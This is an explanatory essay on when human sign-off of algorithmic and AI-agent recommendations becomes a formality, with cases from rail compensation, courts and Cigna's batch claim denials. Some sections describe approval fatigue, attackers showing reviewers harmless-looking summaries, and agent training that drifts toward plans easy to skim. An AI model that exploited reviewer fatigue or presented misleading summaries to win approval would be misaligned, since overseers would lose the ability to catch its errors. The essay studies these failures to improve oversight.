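# Evidence that human approval of automated recommendations has become nominal

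## What it means for a human approval to be nominal

Many organisations use software that recommends decisions and employ people who must approve them before they take effect. An insurer's program recommends refusing a claim, and a doctor signs the refusal. A moderation system recommends taking down a post, and an employee confirms. A coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs software for a user, proposes a command and runs it only after a person clicks to approve it. In each case, the person is there to stop wrong recommendations.

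An approval is nominal if the person would have given it in the same case whether the recommendation was right or wrong. In terms of probability, approval is fully nominal when P(approve | wrong) equals P(approve | right), and the person's judgement matters more the further the first falls below the second. Approval can therefore be more or less nominal, and the degree can vary with the kind of error. For example, a doctor who notices every misspelt name may miss every mistaken diagnosis.

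The definition does not depend on the reviewer's effort. A doctor may read every word of a case summary that omits the decisive test result, and she will then approve the wrong recommendation just as she would have approved the right one. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for a related idea, an arrangement in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. Approval can be nominal for that reason, but also because a capable reviewer has stopped looking.

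British data protection law draws a similar line, giving people extra rights against decisions that a machine makes alone. Under the provisions on *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended with full effect from 5 February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the national regulator, repeats this test in its guidance page *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*. In 2019 the ICO warned that the law might treat decisions as solely automated where reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). Unlike the counterfactual definition, that warning puts the burden of proof on the organisation, even though a reviewer who kept no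 notes may still have thought hard. In March 2026 the ICO reported that employers described their hiring tools as decision support when often there was no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026).

### One recommendation from system to effect

Suppose a railway company pays compensation for late trains. A program reads each claim and recommends paying or refusing it. The recommendation takes effect only after a clerk, called the reviewer, approves it.

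A passenger claims compensation for a train that arrived 70 minutes late. The program wrongly matches the ticket to an earlier train, which ran on time, and recommends refusal. It logs the time, the data it used and perhaps a confidence score. The clerk's screen shows the word "refuse", a two-line summary and a link to the running record for that day. The company's server records when the clerk opened the case and whether she followed the link. She then approves the recommendation or overrides it (rejects or changes it). Either click leaves a timestamp and her name, and some employers also require a written reason. If the software lets her select forty claims and approve them in one action, called a batch approval, all forty carry the same timestamp. Once she approves the refusal, the company sends the passenger a letter. If the passenger appeals and somebody checks the running record, the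 company pays the claim and adds a reversal to the file.

All of these traces are indirect. The interval between opening and clicking limits how long the clerk can have looked at that screen, but she may have spent that time on the telephone. An opened link proves little more than that the running record reached her screen. Written reasons are harder to fake, unless she pastes the same sentence each time. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on safeguards against discriminatory AI, rates requiring reasons for agreeing or disagreeing as probably the strongest protection against rubber-stamping, but notes that researchers still need to find out which forms of documentation improve decisions. Changes over time may be more telling than any single entry. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays constant, or that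 fail to rise when the agent's work becomes more complicated.

In one month, the program handles 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong, an error rate of 5%. The clerk overrides 30 recommendations, so her approval rate, the share she accepts, is 97%. Of those 30 overrides, 25 were of wrong recommendations, so she stopped 25 of the 50 errors, a catch rate of 50%. The other five are false overrides, rejections of recommendations that were right.

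A colleague of hers who rejects every thirty-third claim to look busy also has an approval rate of 97%. He stops one or two of the 50 wrong recommendations by luck, since he rejects about 3% of recommendations whether they are right or wrong. Unlike hers, his approvals are nominal, but a manager who saw only the approval rate could not tell the two clerks apart. Appeals might help. If 40 refused passengers appeal and the company reverses 10 of the refusals, the reversal rate is 25%, but that rate excludes refused passengers who don't appeal.

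A single approval is even weaker evidence of whether the reviewer checked the recommendation. Careful and careless reviewers both approve correct recommendations, and their records can look identical. Only wrong recommendations can reveal the difference, and during live work nobody knows which ones are wrong. Planted errors are appealing because the organisation makes those recommendations wrong on purpose and can see whether the reviewer stops them.

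### What a real review needs

The clerk needs to see the running record as well as the recommendation. If her screen shows only the verdict and a summary that the program wrote from the same mistaken match, she cannot tell a wrong refusal from a right one, however careful she is. Access to the record is not enough. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the relevant cues must be available, and that the person must notice them and then interpret them correctly. What a reviewer can notice also depends on when in the process the system asks for approval. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves an AI agent's general plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a later command.

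We can calculate whether the clerk has time to check each claim. Suppose looking up a train takes three minutes. At 1,000 claims a month, she faces about 50 per working day, and the lookups take two and a half hours. At 10,000 claims, she has less than a minute for each, which is too little time to look up the train. AI agents leave reviewers far less time per decision than a claims office would, since they can act faster than people can review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that scrutiny can collapse unnoticed long before any particular failure slips through. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend a minimum review budget for safety-critical decisions, which would at least require someone to calculate the time available for each one.

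Competence is the ability to tell a good recommendation from a bad one when given the evidence. People who supervise a system for long enough may lose the skill of doing the task themselves, and with it the ability to judge the system's output.

Meaningful approval also requires authority to refuse. This depends formally on whether the clerk's override changes the outcome, and practically on how much trouble the override causes her. Gaube and colleagues list willingness to act alongside permission and skill, and they warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. If approving takes one click while refusing takes a form and a conversation with a supervisor, her authority is mostly formal. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends against giving the job to anyone who benefits when the output is approved. The request must also come before the agent does anything irreversible.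 Otherwise, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* classes the exchange as "notification rather than control".

The ICO's 2026 draft guidance covers much of the same ground. According to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026), it calls for trained reviewers who see the relevant data, have the power to alter the decision, and use that power before the decision takes effect. These conditions are necessary, but experiments suggest that they are not sufficient, because people who can see the evidence and are free to act on it still accept a machine's incorrect recommendations.

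### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, even when the suggestion is wrong. The classic evidence comes from the psychologist Linda Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s. In her experiment, 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when something needed a response. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and displayed what to do. Skitka told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Over 100 events, the aid gave six wrong instructions and failed to announce six other events.

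On average, the students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though they had accurate instruments in front of them. Only one student followed none. They also missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students working without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six. The students with the aid followed it even though they thought it was fallible. They estimated its accuracy at about 82%, when the true figure was 94%.

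The aid still raised overall accuracy, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy would have seen an improvement and no sign that the check on the aid's mistakes had weakened.

Skitka then tested some obvious remedies on 144 more students. Adding a second crew member made no difference, nor did training people that they must verify each instruction or displaying the word "Verify" beside it. Teaching students about the bias beforehand did help. They followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. These undergraduates were also operating a joystick, which office reviewers don't do, but a reviewer with a long queue has divided attention too. Many organisations still turn first to a second signature or a "please verify" notice.

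### Attention when errors are rare

Reviewers also face the difficulty that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 breast radiologists at an urban hospital, over nine months so that cancers stayed at around 1% of the cases the radiologists saw. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

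The two settings differed in more than frequency, since the laboratory readers knew they were in a study. But laboratory experiments that directly vary the frequency also find more misses when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate rose fourfold when targets fell from 50% of trials to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners both show it.

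Why people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare is less settled. The older explanation is that when almost nothing is wrong, people want more evidence before they call something wrong, and they stop searching sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, point to wandering attention instead. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and, after a quarter of the trials, asked whether their thoughts had been elsewhere. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare.

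None of these people were checking a machine's advice, so applying this to approvals is an inference. If it holds, improving a program makes its reviewer worse at catching the errors that remain. The improvement can still be worthwhile. If the railway company's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, a clerk who catches nothing lets through five wrong decisions a month, while the attentive clerk used to let through 25. Passengers are better off, but the company no longer has a safeguard when the program breaks.

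### Why it matters for AI safety

Systems that only advise are often considered safer than systems that act, because a person makes the decision. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early version of this argument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He distinguished an "agent", which calculates the best action and executes it, from a "tool", which displays that action for the user to "consider, use and export or discard", and he thought a very powerful AI would be far safer as a tool. Part of his argument concerns the software alone, since a tool as he describes it has no goal that would give it a reason to mislead anyone. The rest depends on the user sometimes discarding a recommendation. If the user approves everything, the outcome is the same as with an agent, apart from a short delay. Current practice relies heavily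 on user approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that major agent platforms are converging on a pause before consequential actions and an explicit, recorded human decision. It also reports that two AI companies, Perplexity and Anthropic, regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, because users who grow used to the prompts start approving without scrutiny. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit this by wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

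## Three views of fast and near-unanimous approval

People who study human approval disagree about how to interpret a reviewer who spends a few seconds on each case and almost always agrees with the recommendation. Critics conclude that approval has become a formality. Defenders answer that a good process will often produce fast, near-unanimous approval. Others think that speed and agreement cannot show whether approval is a formality, and want to know how many wrong recommendations the reviewer stops.

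### The case that approval has become a formality

Some critics infer from fast or near-unanimous approval that human review is nominal. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI from public information, discusses reports that officers approved the output of targeting software in as little as twenty seconds, an account the Israeli military disputes. The paper concludes that the officers were present but "not genuinely overseeing anything". *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, argues that if tests show that a machine makes errors and its operator never overrides it, the operator "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says".

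Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, makes a more general argument that does not depend on how fast reviewers work or how often they agree. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts on how officials should supervise algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green's main objection is that almost all the texts assume people can supervise algorithms, while most of the research suggests they can't.

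An organisation can easily avoid restrictions on solely automated decisions by adding a person who signs. Human discretion does change decisions, but often for the worse. American judges frequently override algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, and they tend to detain more people as a result. Several studies that Green cites also found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In London, police officers checking matches from a live facial recognition system believed about three times as many matches as were correct. Green therefore argues that people cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones, whether they tend to accept or override them. A judge, like the railway clerk who rejects every thirty-third claim, can override often without catching many errors.

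Policies that ask for "meaningful" involvement usually require a reviewer who can disagree with the algorithm, understands it, and weighs other information too. Judges can already disagree. Experiments found that explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Automation bias can keep reviewers from giving other information enough weight. Green thinks the task itself is part of the problem. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which may be harder than making the prediction unaided.

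Green's second objection is that a reviewer who cannot catch errors still makes the system look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. The court upheld one man's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them, so there is no reason to use it if it is never allowed to change one.

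The reviewer also becomes the person to blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose such a system bear more responsibility than the detective who relied on it.

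Much of this evidence comes from criminal justice and experiments. Green reports an exception, a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He calls it an open empirical question how much oversight could improve with better training and design. Until someone shows that oversight works in a given case, he would assume it does not.

#### How supervising an agent may wear down the supervisor

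Green doubts that reviewers could catch errors in the first place. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that even a capable reviewer gets worse at the job by doing it.

Suppose a programmer hands most of her work to a coding agent. Her skills fade because she writes less code, and she loses track of what the agent has done because it works quickly and produces long records. Nearly all of its occasional requests for approval are harmless, so she begins to approve them out of habit. When a dangerous request arrives, she is less able to judge it than when she started using the agent, and less likely to examine it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this pattern in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is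 to take over when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues add that approval can create a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents using user signals, including approval. A tired user is likely to approve a confident plan that is easy to skim. If developers count her approval as a success, her fatigue weakens the agent's training as well as its supervision, because training will favour more plans of that kind, which make the next review harder.

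The paper presents this loop as a possibility and does not demonstrate it in a deployed agent. Its evidence for a decline in reviewers is also indirect. It comes largely from older forms of automation, from programmers' accounts of their own work, and from early studies of other uses of AI, such as one that measured brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. The paper considers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and replies that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise steps in a plan already under way. That is a good reason to expect the adjustment to be harder, though it doesn't show that people will fail to make it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, raises the further concern that agents can act across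 many systems at once, so a small mistake can spread through a whole workflow.

#### Two remedies

Green wants institutions to justify a system before they use it. An agency would first write a report showing that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, that the algorithm is reliable, and that people can supervise it. The evidence on supervision would come from experiments, first with members of the public and then with the officials who will supervise the algorithm. The agency could not adopt the algorithm until the public or an elected body had approved the report. Green bases this proposal on a law in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

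Mitchell and colleagues propose changing how reviewers work. Developers could have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or ask them what evidence would change their minds. The agent could ask only about actions that need human judgement and leave the rest to automatic checks. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them do some of the work without AI. They could also track whether reviewers disagree less often as the day goes on, although Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that people may start to change their behaviour to suit the measure.

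The remedies overlap, since Green also sees promise in having people decide before they see the algorithm's suggestion. But he thinks some systems should not exist, and that a better reviewer would only make an unjust system harder to oppose. Mitchell and colleagues mostly take the use of agents as given. Each remedy doesn't help in some cases. Nobody will hold a public consultation before a programmer installs a coding agent on her laptop, and rest breaks for officials won't help someone whose benefits depend on an algorithm the agency should never have bought.

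### The case for fast approval

Suppose the railway company's lawyers have decided exactly which delays earn compensation, and its engineers have tested the program on thousands of old claims. By the time a claim reaches the clerk, other people have made most of the difficult decisions. She may need only a few seconds to see that a train arrived on time. If the program is right 99.5% of the time, a perfect clerk would approve 99.5% of its recommendations. If she misses an error, the passenger can appeal. The American health insurer Cigna has used a version of this argument to defend denying claims rapidly.

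Parts of the argument are older than AI, and two disputes about American institutions show how sound those parts are. In both, people were reviewing other people's work, so the disputes help with interpreting fast and near-unanimous approval but are not evidence about automation bias.

#### Fifty appeals in a day

The Board of Immigration Appeals hears appeals against the decisions of American immigration judges. Until 1999, three-member panels usually decided them. The Department of Justice's *Executive Office for Immigration Review; Board of Immigration Appeals* (1999) let a single member confirm a decision, on the ground that in many appeals one person can "reliably determine" that the original result was correct. Later rules gave every case to a single member unless it fell into one of six categories reserved for panels. The Department of Justice explained that a staff attorney thoroughly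 reviews each case before it reaches the board member, and that the time saved goes to cases with significant issues. The ten minutes a member spends on a case may therefore follow a much longer review by the attorney.

The Los Angeles Times' *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed* reported in January 2003 that two board members had each signed more than 50 cases on one day, or about one every ten minutes over nine hours. The department replied that decisions were dated the day they were mailed, not necessarily the day a member decided them. Privately, board members did not dispute that some of them were deciding as many as 50 cases a day.

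One of those two members had rejected the appeal of a Lebanese asylum seeker named Albathani, who took the matter to the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit. The judges agreed that nobody could review the record of his hearing in ten minutes, but they would not infer "from these numbers alone" that the required review was not taking place. They went through the file themselves, which took considerably longer than a day. They found enough in it to support the decision, so any lapse by the board member would have been harmless. The court did not determine whether the board member would have noticed if the immigration judge had been wrong, which is the test of whether his approval was nominal.

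The outcomes are also hard to interpret. *The Dangers of “Streamlining” Immigration* (2018) reports that single members decided 7% of asylum appeals in the applicant's favour, compared with 52% for panels of three. But the rules sent the weaker appeals to single members, so there would have been some gap even if everyone had judged perfectly.

#### A court that approves 99% of applications

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which authorises secret surveillance in the United States, approves more than 99% of the applications it receives. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told the Senate in 2013 that this figure covers only final applications. According to the Washington Examiner's *Secret spy court speaks*, he wrote that the government alters or withholds many applications before that stage, often after learning that a judge would refuse them. A staff attorney passes the judge's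 preliminary view to the government, and *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp* suggests that this step may explain the near-perfect approval rate. The legal blog Lawfare reported that the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of submissions between July and September 2013.

An approval rate can thus hide a lot of disagreement. A programmer who twice tells a coding agent to revise its plan and then accepts the third version may leave a record of one approval and no overrides. Finding a high approval rate elsewhere is less reassuring. According to another Lawfare article, American courts refused only five of 13,593 ordinary wiretap applications between 2008 and 2012, which makes the surveillance court look strict by comparison. But the courts may have refused so few because investigators screen their applications carefully or because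 judges approve nearly anything.

#### Why more overrides may not help

Some regulators treat routine agreement as a warning sign, so an organisation might ask its reviewers for more overrides. Defenders of fast approval can point to evidence that this would often make decisions worse. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes one study in which judges followed a risk assessment's recommendations only 70% of the time, and another in which only some judges did better than the algorithm. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

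Green agrees with the defenders here. He thinks an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs many overrides to be safe. Where a decision calls for little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous and open tests, he would let the algorithm decide most cases, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. His conditions are strict, but an organisation that met them would have a good answer to the complaint that its staff rarely disagreed with the algorithm.

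A more accurate system does not always reduce harm or its supervisors' workload. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency whose screening software halves its error rate while AI-assisted development triples the number of applications. Harmful approvals rise by half, since 3 × ½ = 1.5. The paper also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

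#### Stepping in when something goes wrong

Defenders can argue that supervising an AI agent well does not require approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By around 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (continuous stretches of the agent's work) compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic infers that people move from checking every action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

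The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reads the same figures less generously, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The reasons for interrupting also weaken Anthropic's case. About a third of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Neither figure measures how many harmful actions users missed. One Anthropic finding does support stepping in late. On its wider platform, where customers build their own agents, its model classified only 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible. Users can therefore undo most mistakes they notice afterwards, but someone has to catch an irreversible one before it happens.

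Other people may also catch what the first reviewer misses. Gaube and colleagues recommend spreading oversight over several layers. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects individual reports, a safety officer looks for patterns across many patients, and a clinical lead can suspend the tool. Appeals could be another layer, but Green objects that they begin only after the harm has happened and depend on the injured person having the knowledge and means to complain.

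One defence in all of this is that the reviewer exercises judgement quickly. The other is that she exercises none, and that this is acceptable because somebody else does. The second defence concedes that her approval is nominal. If a board member signs whatever the staff attorney hands him, the attorney is doing the review, and we need to know whether the attorney would stop a wrong decision. An organisation that relies on this defence should be able to name the person who would stop one.

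### The case for counting the errors that reviewers stop

The third view is that review times and approval rates alone cannot show whether human approval has become nominal. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They treat the reviewer's task as signal detection, a standard way of describing how people pick out something important among things that look similar.

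In signal detection, a reviewer's performance depends on two numbers: her catch rate, c, and the share of right recommendations that she rejects, f. Her ability to tell the two apart is

d′ = z(c) − z(f)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The railway clerk who stopped 25 of 50 errors and wrongly rejected 5 of 950 correct recommendations has c = 0.5 and f ≈ 0.005, which gives a d′ of about 2.6. Her colleague who rejects every thirty-third claim has the same c and f, so his d′ is zero.

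The override rate mixes these numbers together. If a share e of the recommendations is wrong, then

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

and both clerks come out at 3%. A manager could double the rate by telling the colleague to reject twice as many claims, and he would still have no idea which ones were wrong. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore warns against treating a high correction rate as proof of good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the statistics.

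Researchers can separate the two numbers when they know the right answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this for experiments in which people first decide alone and then see the AI's recommendation. Using only the cases where the person and the AI disagree, it calculates how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and when it is wrong. Where people gave no first answer, it estimates these rates from a control group that worked without AI. For systems in use, *READY or Not* asks organisations to measure how often review succeeds, or at least to state their assumptions.

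Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, compared this kind of evidence with the usual signs. They asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six programming tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible test in two others, and in the remaining two contained a mistake that the visible tests missed. They told participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

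Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes with a usable result, or 39%. Their confidence barely predicted whether they had fixed a mistake, and they rated it four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one. Skill was a better predictor, as advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%. People who had used AI agents more did no better than the rest.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference may be time spent repairing the mistake after finding it, so time may be a less reliable way to judge reviewers than these averages suggest. Activity was a poor sign of success, since participants went without typing for 62% of the time in successful tasks, compared with 43% in the others. They may have been reading or thinking.

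Most people do not have this kind of evidence. A refused passenger cannot plant errors in the railway company's queue, and the company may prefer not to look. Without the evidence, somebody has to decide what to assume. Green would assume that review fails until the agency proves otherwise, while the First Circuit assumed that review was happening until somebody produced evidence of systematic violations. People who agree that the figures are inconclusive can therefore still disagree about whether to let the system run.

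### Where the views part

A short review rules out any check that takes longer. The First Circuit accepted this much when it said that the hearing record could not be read in ten minutes. To prove more than that, a critic has to show that the missing check would have revealed an error and that nobody had already done it. Long reviews prove even less, since Dissanayake's participants spent almost six minutes on average with code and still missed its mistakes.

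**What agreement proves.** Agreement is much more informative when we know the error rate. Reviewers stop errors only by overriding them, so the share they catch is at most the override rate divided by the error rate. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers override 1%, they stop at most a fifth of the errors, even if every override is correct. The number of cases also matters. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, a perfect reviewer has an 82% chance of finding nothing to override in 20 cases, but only about a one in 23,000 chance in 1,000 cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* claims that an operator who never overrides is not reviewing, which is reasonable only if the record is long. Even a long record doesn't show whether the operator failed to look or looked and missed the errors.

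Defenders usually point to the reviewer's formal power to refuse, and critics to the consequences she would face for refusing. In Albathani's case, outside groups argued that board members were hurrying because the Attorney General planned to cut the board from 23 members to 11, and those who wanted to keep their jobs had to meet his expectations. If that was true, each member could still send a case to a full panel but had a strong reason not to. The surveillance court's records, by contrast, can understate how often judges refused, because a judge who got an application withdrawn had in effect refused it without adding to the count.

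When appeals overturn many decisions, critics see errors that the first reviewer should have caught, while defenders see evidence that the appeals process works. Both can be right. What the reversals show depends partly on who appeals, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may not appeal because they do not know the procedure or fear the consequences. It also recommends checking that a different person re-examines the case. Even then, a low number of reversals would not be reassuring if the second reviewer saw only the summary that misled the first.

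**Whether anyone catches the errors.** People who agree to count errors may still disagree about whether to count only the clerk's catches or also the corrections made on appeal. Suppose the railway program wrongly refuses 100 claims. The clerk stops 20 of them, and appeals later correct half of the other 80. The company can say that its process corrected 60% of the errors. A critic can say that the clerk stopped only 20%, that 40 passengers had to appeal to get their money, and that another 40 never got it.

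## Seconds per decision and insurance claims denied in batches

In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The investigation, conducted with The Capitol Forum, drew on internal company records and interviews with former Cigna doctors and executives. Cigna says the figure is inaccurate. Patients have since sued, so both sides have had to explain what they think the doctors were doing.

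### How PxDx worked

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna employs doctors called medical directors to do this. A nurse usually screens the claim before a medical director decides, and former executives said that each refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many routine tests cost about as much, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay the claim without checking it.

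Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna brought in to find savings, told ProPublica that his team drew up a list of tests and procedures, with the illnesses for which Cigna would accept each one. Cigna named the list PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Muney said he had earlier worked on a similar system at UnitedHealthcare.

Cigna uses software to check whether the procedure code on a claim matches the diagnosis code. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the software flags the claim for refusal and sends it to a medical director, who signs refusals electronically in batches. The patient then gets a letter, signed by that doctor, saying the procedure was not medically necessary. One former Cigna doctor said that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

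Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases each had handled. In January and February 2022, one doctor denied 121,000 claims, another more than 80,000, and a third more than 63,000.

The doctor with 121,000 refusals also signed Cigna's letter refusing to pay $350 for a blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain. His own doctor had suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though one would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. The first Cigna doctor had therefore approved at least one wrong refusal, but one case is not enough to estimate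 how often doctors catch such errors.

### A hundred hours of work

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours. One person could do that in two and a half working weeks.

The scorecard allows a separate calculation. Two months contain about 40 working days. A doctor who spent eight hours of every one of them on PxDx and did nothing else would have 1,152,000 seconds, which is 9.5 seconds for each of 121,000 refusals. This needs only a count and a calendar, so it holds even if Cigna is right that the 1.2 seconds is wrong. (Cigna has also called the reporters' copy of its early 2022 dashboard inaccurate, but would not tell them what was wrong with it.)

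A batch of 50 claims would take about eight minutes at 9.5 seconds per claim and one minute at 1.2 seconds per claim. The former doctor remembered a batch taking ten seconds. All three figures can be true because the first is an upper limit for one very busy doctor, the second is an average over many doctors, and the third is one person's description of the job.

None of these figures measures how long anyone looked at a particular claim. Suppose a medical director opens a list of 50 refusals, reads one for a minute and signs them all. Her average is 1.2 seconds per claim, the same as that of a colleague who opens the list, spends a minute answering an email and then signs. ProPublica took the average from company documents and does not explain how Cigna calculated it, so we can't tell whether doctors spent the recorded time reading, waiting for a page to load or doing something else.

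### The unopened files

The stronger evidence concerns what the doctors could see. Former employees told ProPublica that medical directors did not look at patient records when they signed PxDx refusals. Muney, who had no obvious reason to criticize the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims the software routed for refusal lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender.

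Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarised their cases, Cigna said medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the applicable coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". Cigna did not list the patient's medical record.

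A doctor who used those items could catch some errors, such as a code the software had misread or a list that was out of date. But she could not discover that a receptionist had entered the wrong diagnosis, or that the patient needed the test for a reason the code didn't express. She would sign the refusal whether or not it was right, even if she had an hour instead of a second. Approval was therefore nominal, even by Cigna's own account, for errors that only the medical record can reveal.

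The former doctors said that the scorecard counted refusals. ProPublica found no figures for how many claims the software flagged or how many of those the doctors decided to pay. Without these figures, nobody outside Cigna can work out how often the doctors approved the software's recommendations, let alone how well they caught the other errors.

### Four minutes for other decisions

Cigna's doctors had much longer for other kinds of review. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, Rucker and Armstrong (2024) examined the company's dashboards for January and February 2022, which gave a "handle time" for each type of task. The handle time was four minutes for a prior authorisation, in which the insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. It was two to five minutes for most drug requests and four and a half minutes for hospital discharge decisions. Cigna said these were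 the average times its doctors took. Debby Day, who worked there as a medical director for more than 15 years, said they were the most a doctor was supposed to spend.

Day thought four minutes was often too short. Nurses prepared the recommendations, and she described mistakes she had found by reading the files. One nurse had entered a mother's name instead of her newborn's on a request for an epilepsy evaluation. Another recommended refusing a neck ultrasound for a patient who had injured a hip and needed the scan. In an appeal, Cigna had refused a test for a patient who supposedly had a sexually transmitted disease but actually had toenail fungus. A reviewer who read only the nurse's summary and the coverage policy might have agreed with all three refusals.

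Day was slower than most of her colleagues, and in October 2020 Cigna put her on an improvement plan that required a "productivity level" of at least 70%. Rucker and Armstrong reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors on the dashboard by multiplying the number of cases of each type by its handle time, then dividing by the hours worked. Under that formula, a doctor's score rises when she closes more cases, whether or not she decided them correctly. Day said she and others asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, but nobody would tell them. She and another former medical director said staff used "click and close" to mean accepting a nurse's denial without checking it.

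Cigna disputes much of this. It called Day a disgruntled former employee and said that the reporters' formula might be inaccurate, that the company used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing, and that it does not allow medical directors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation.

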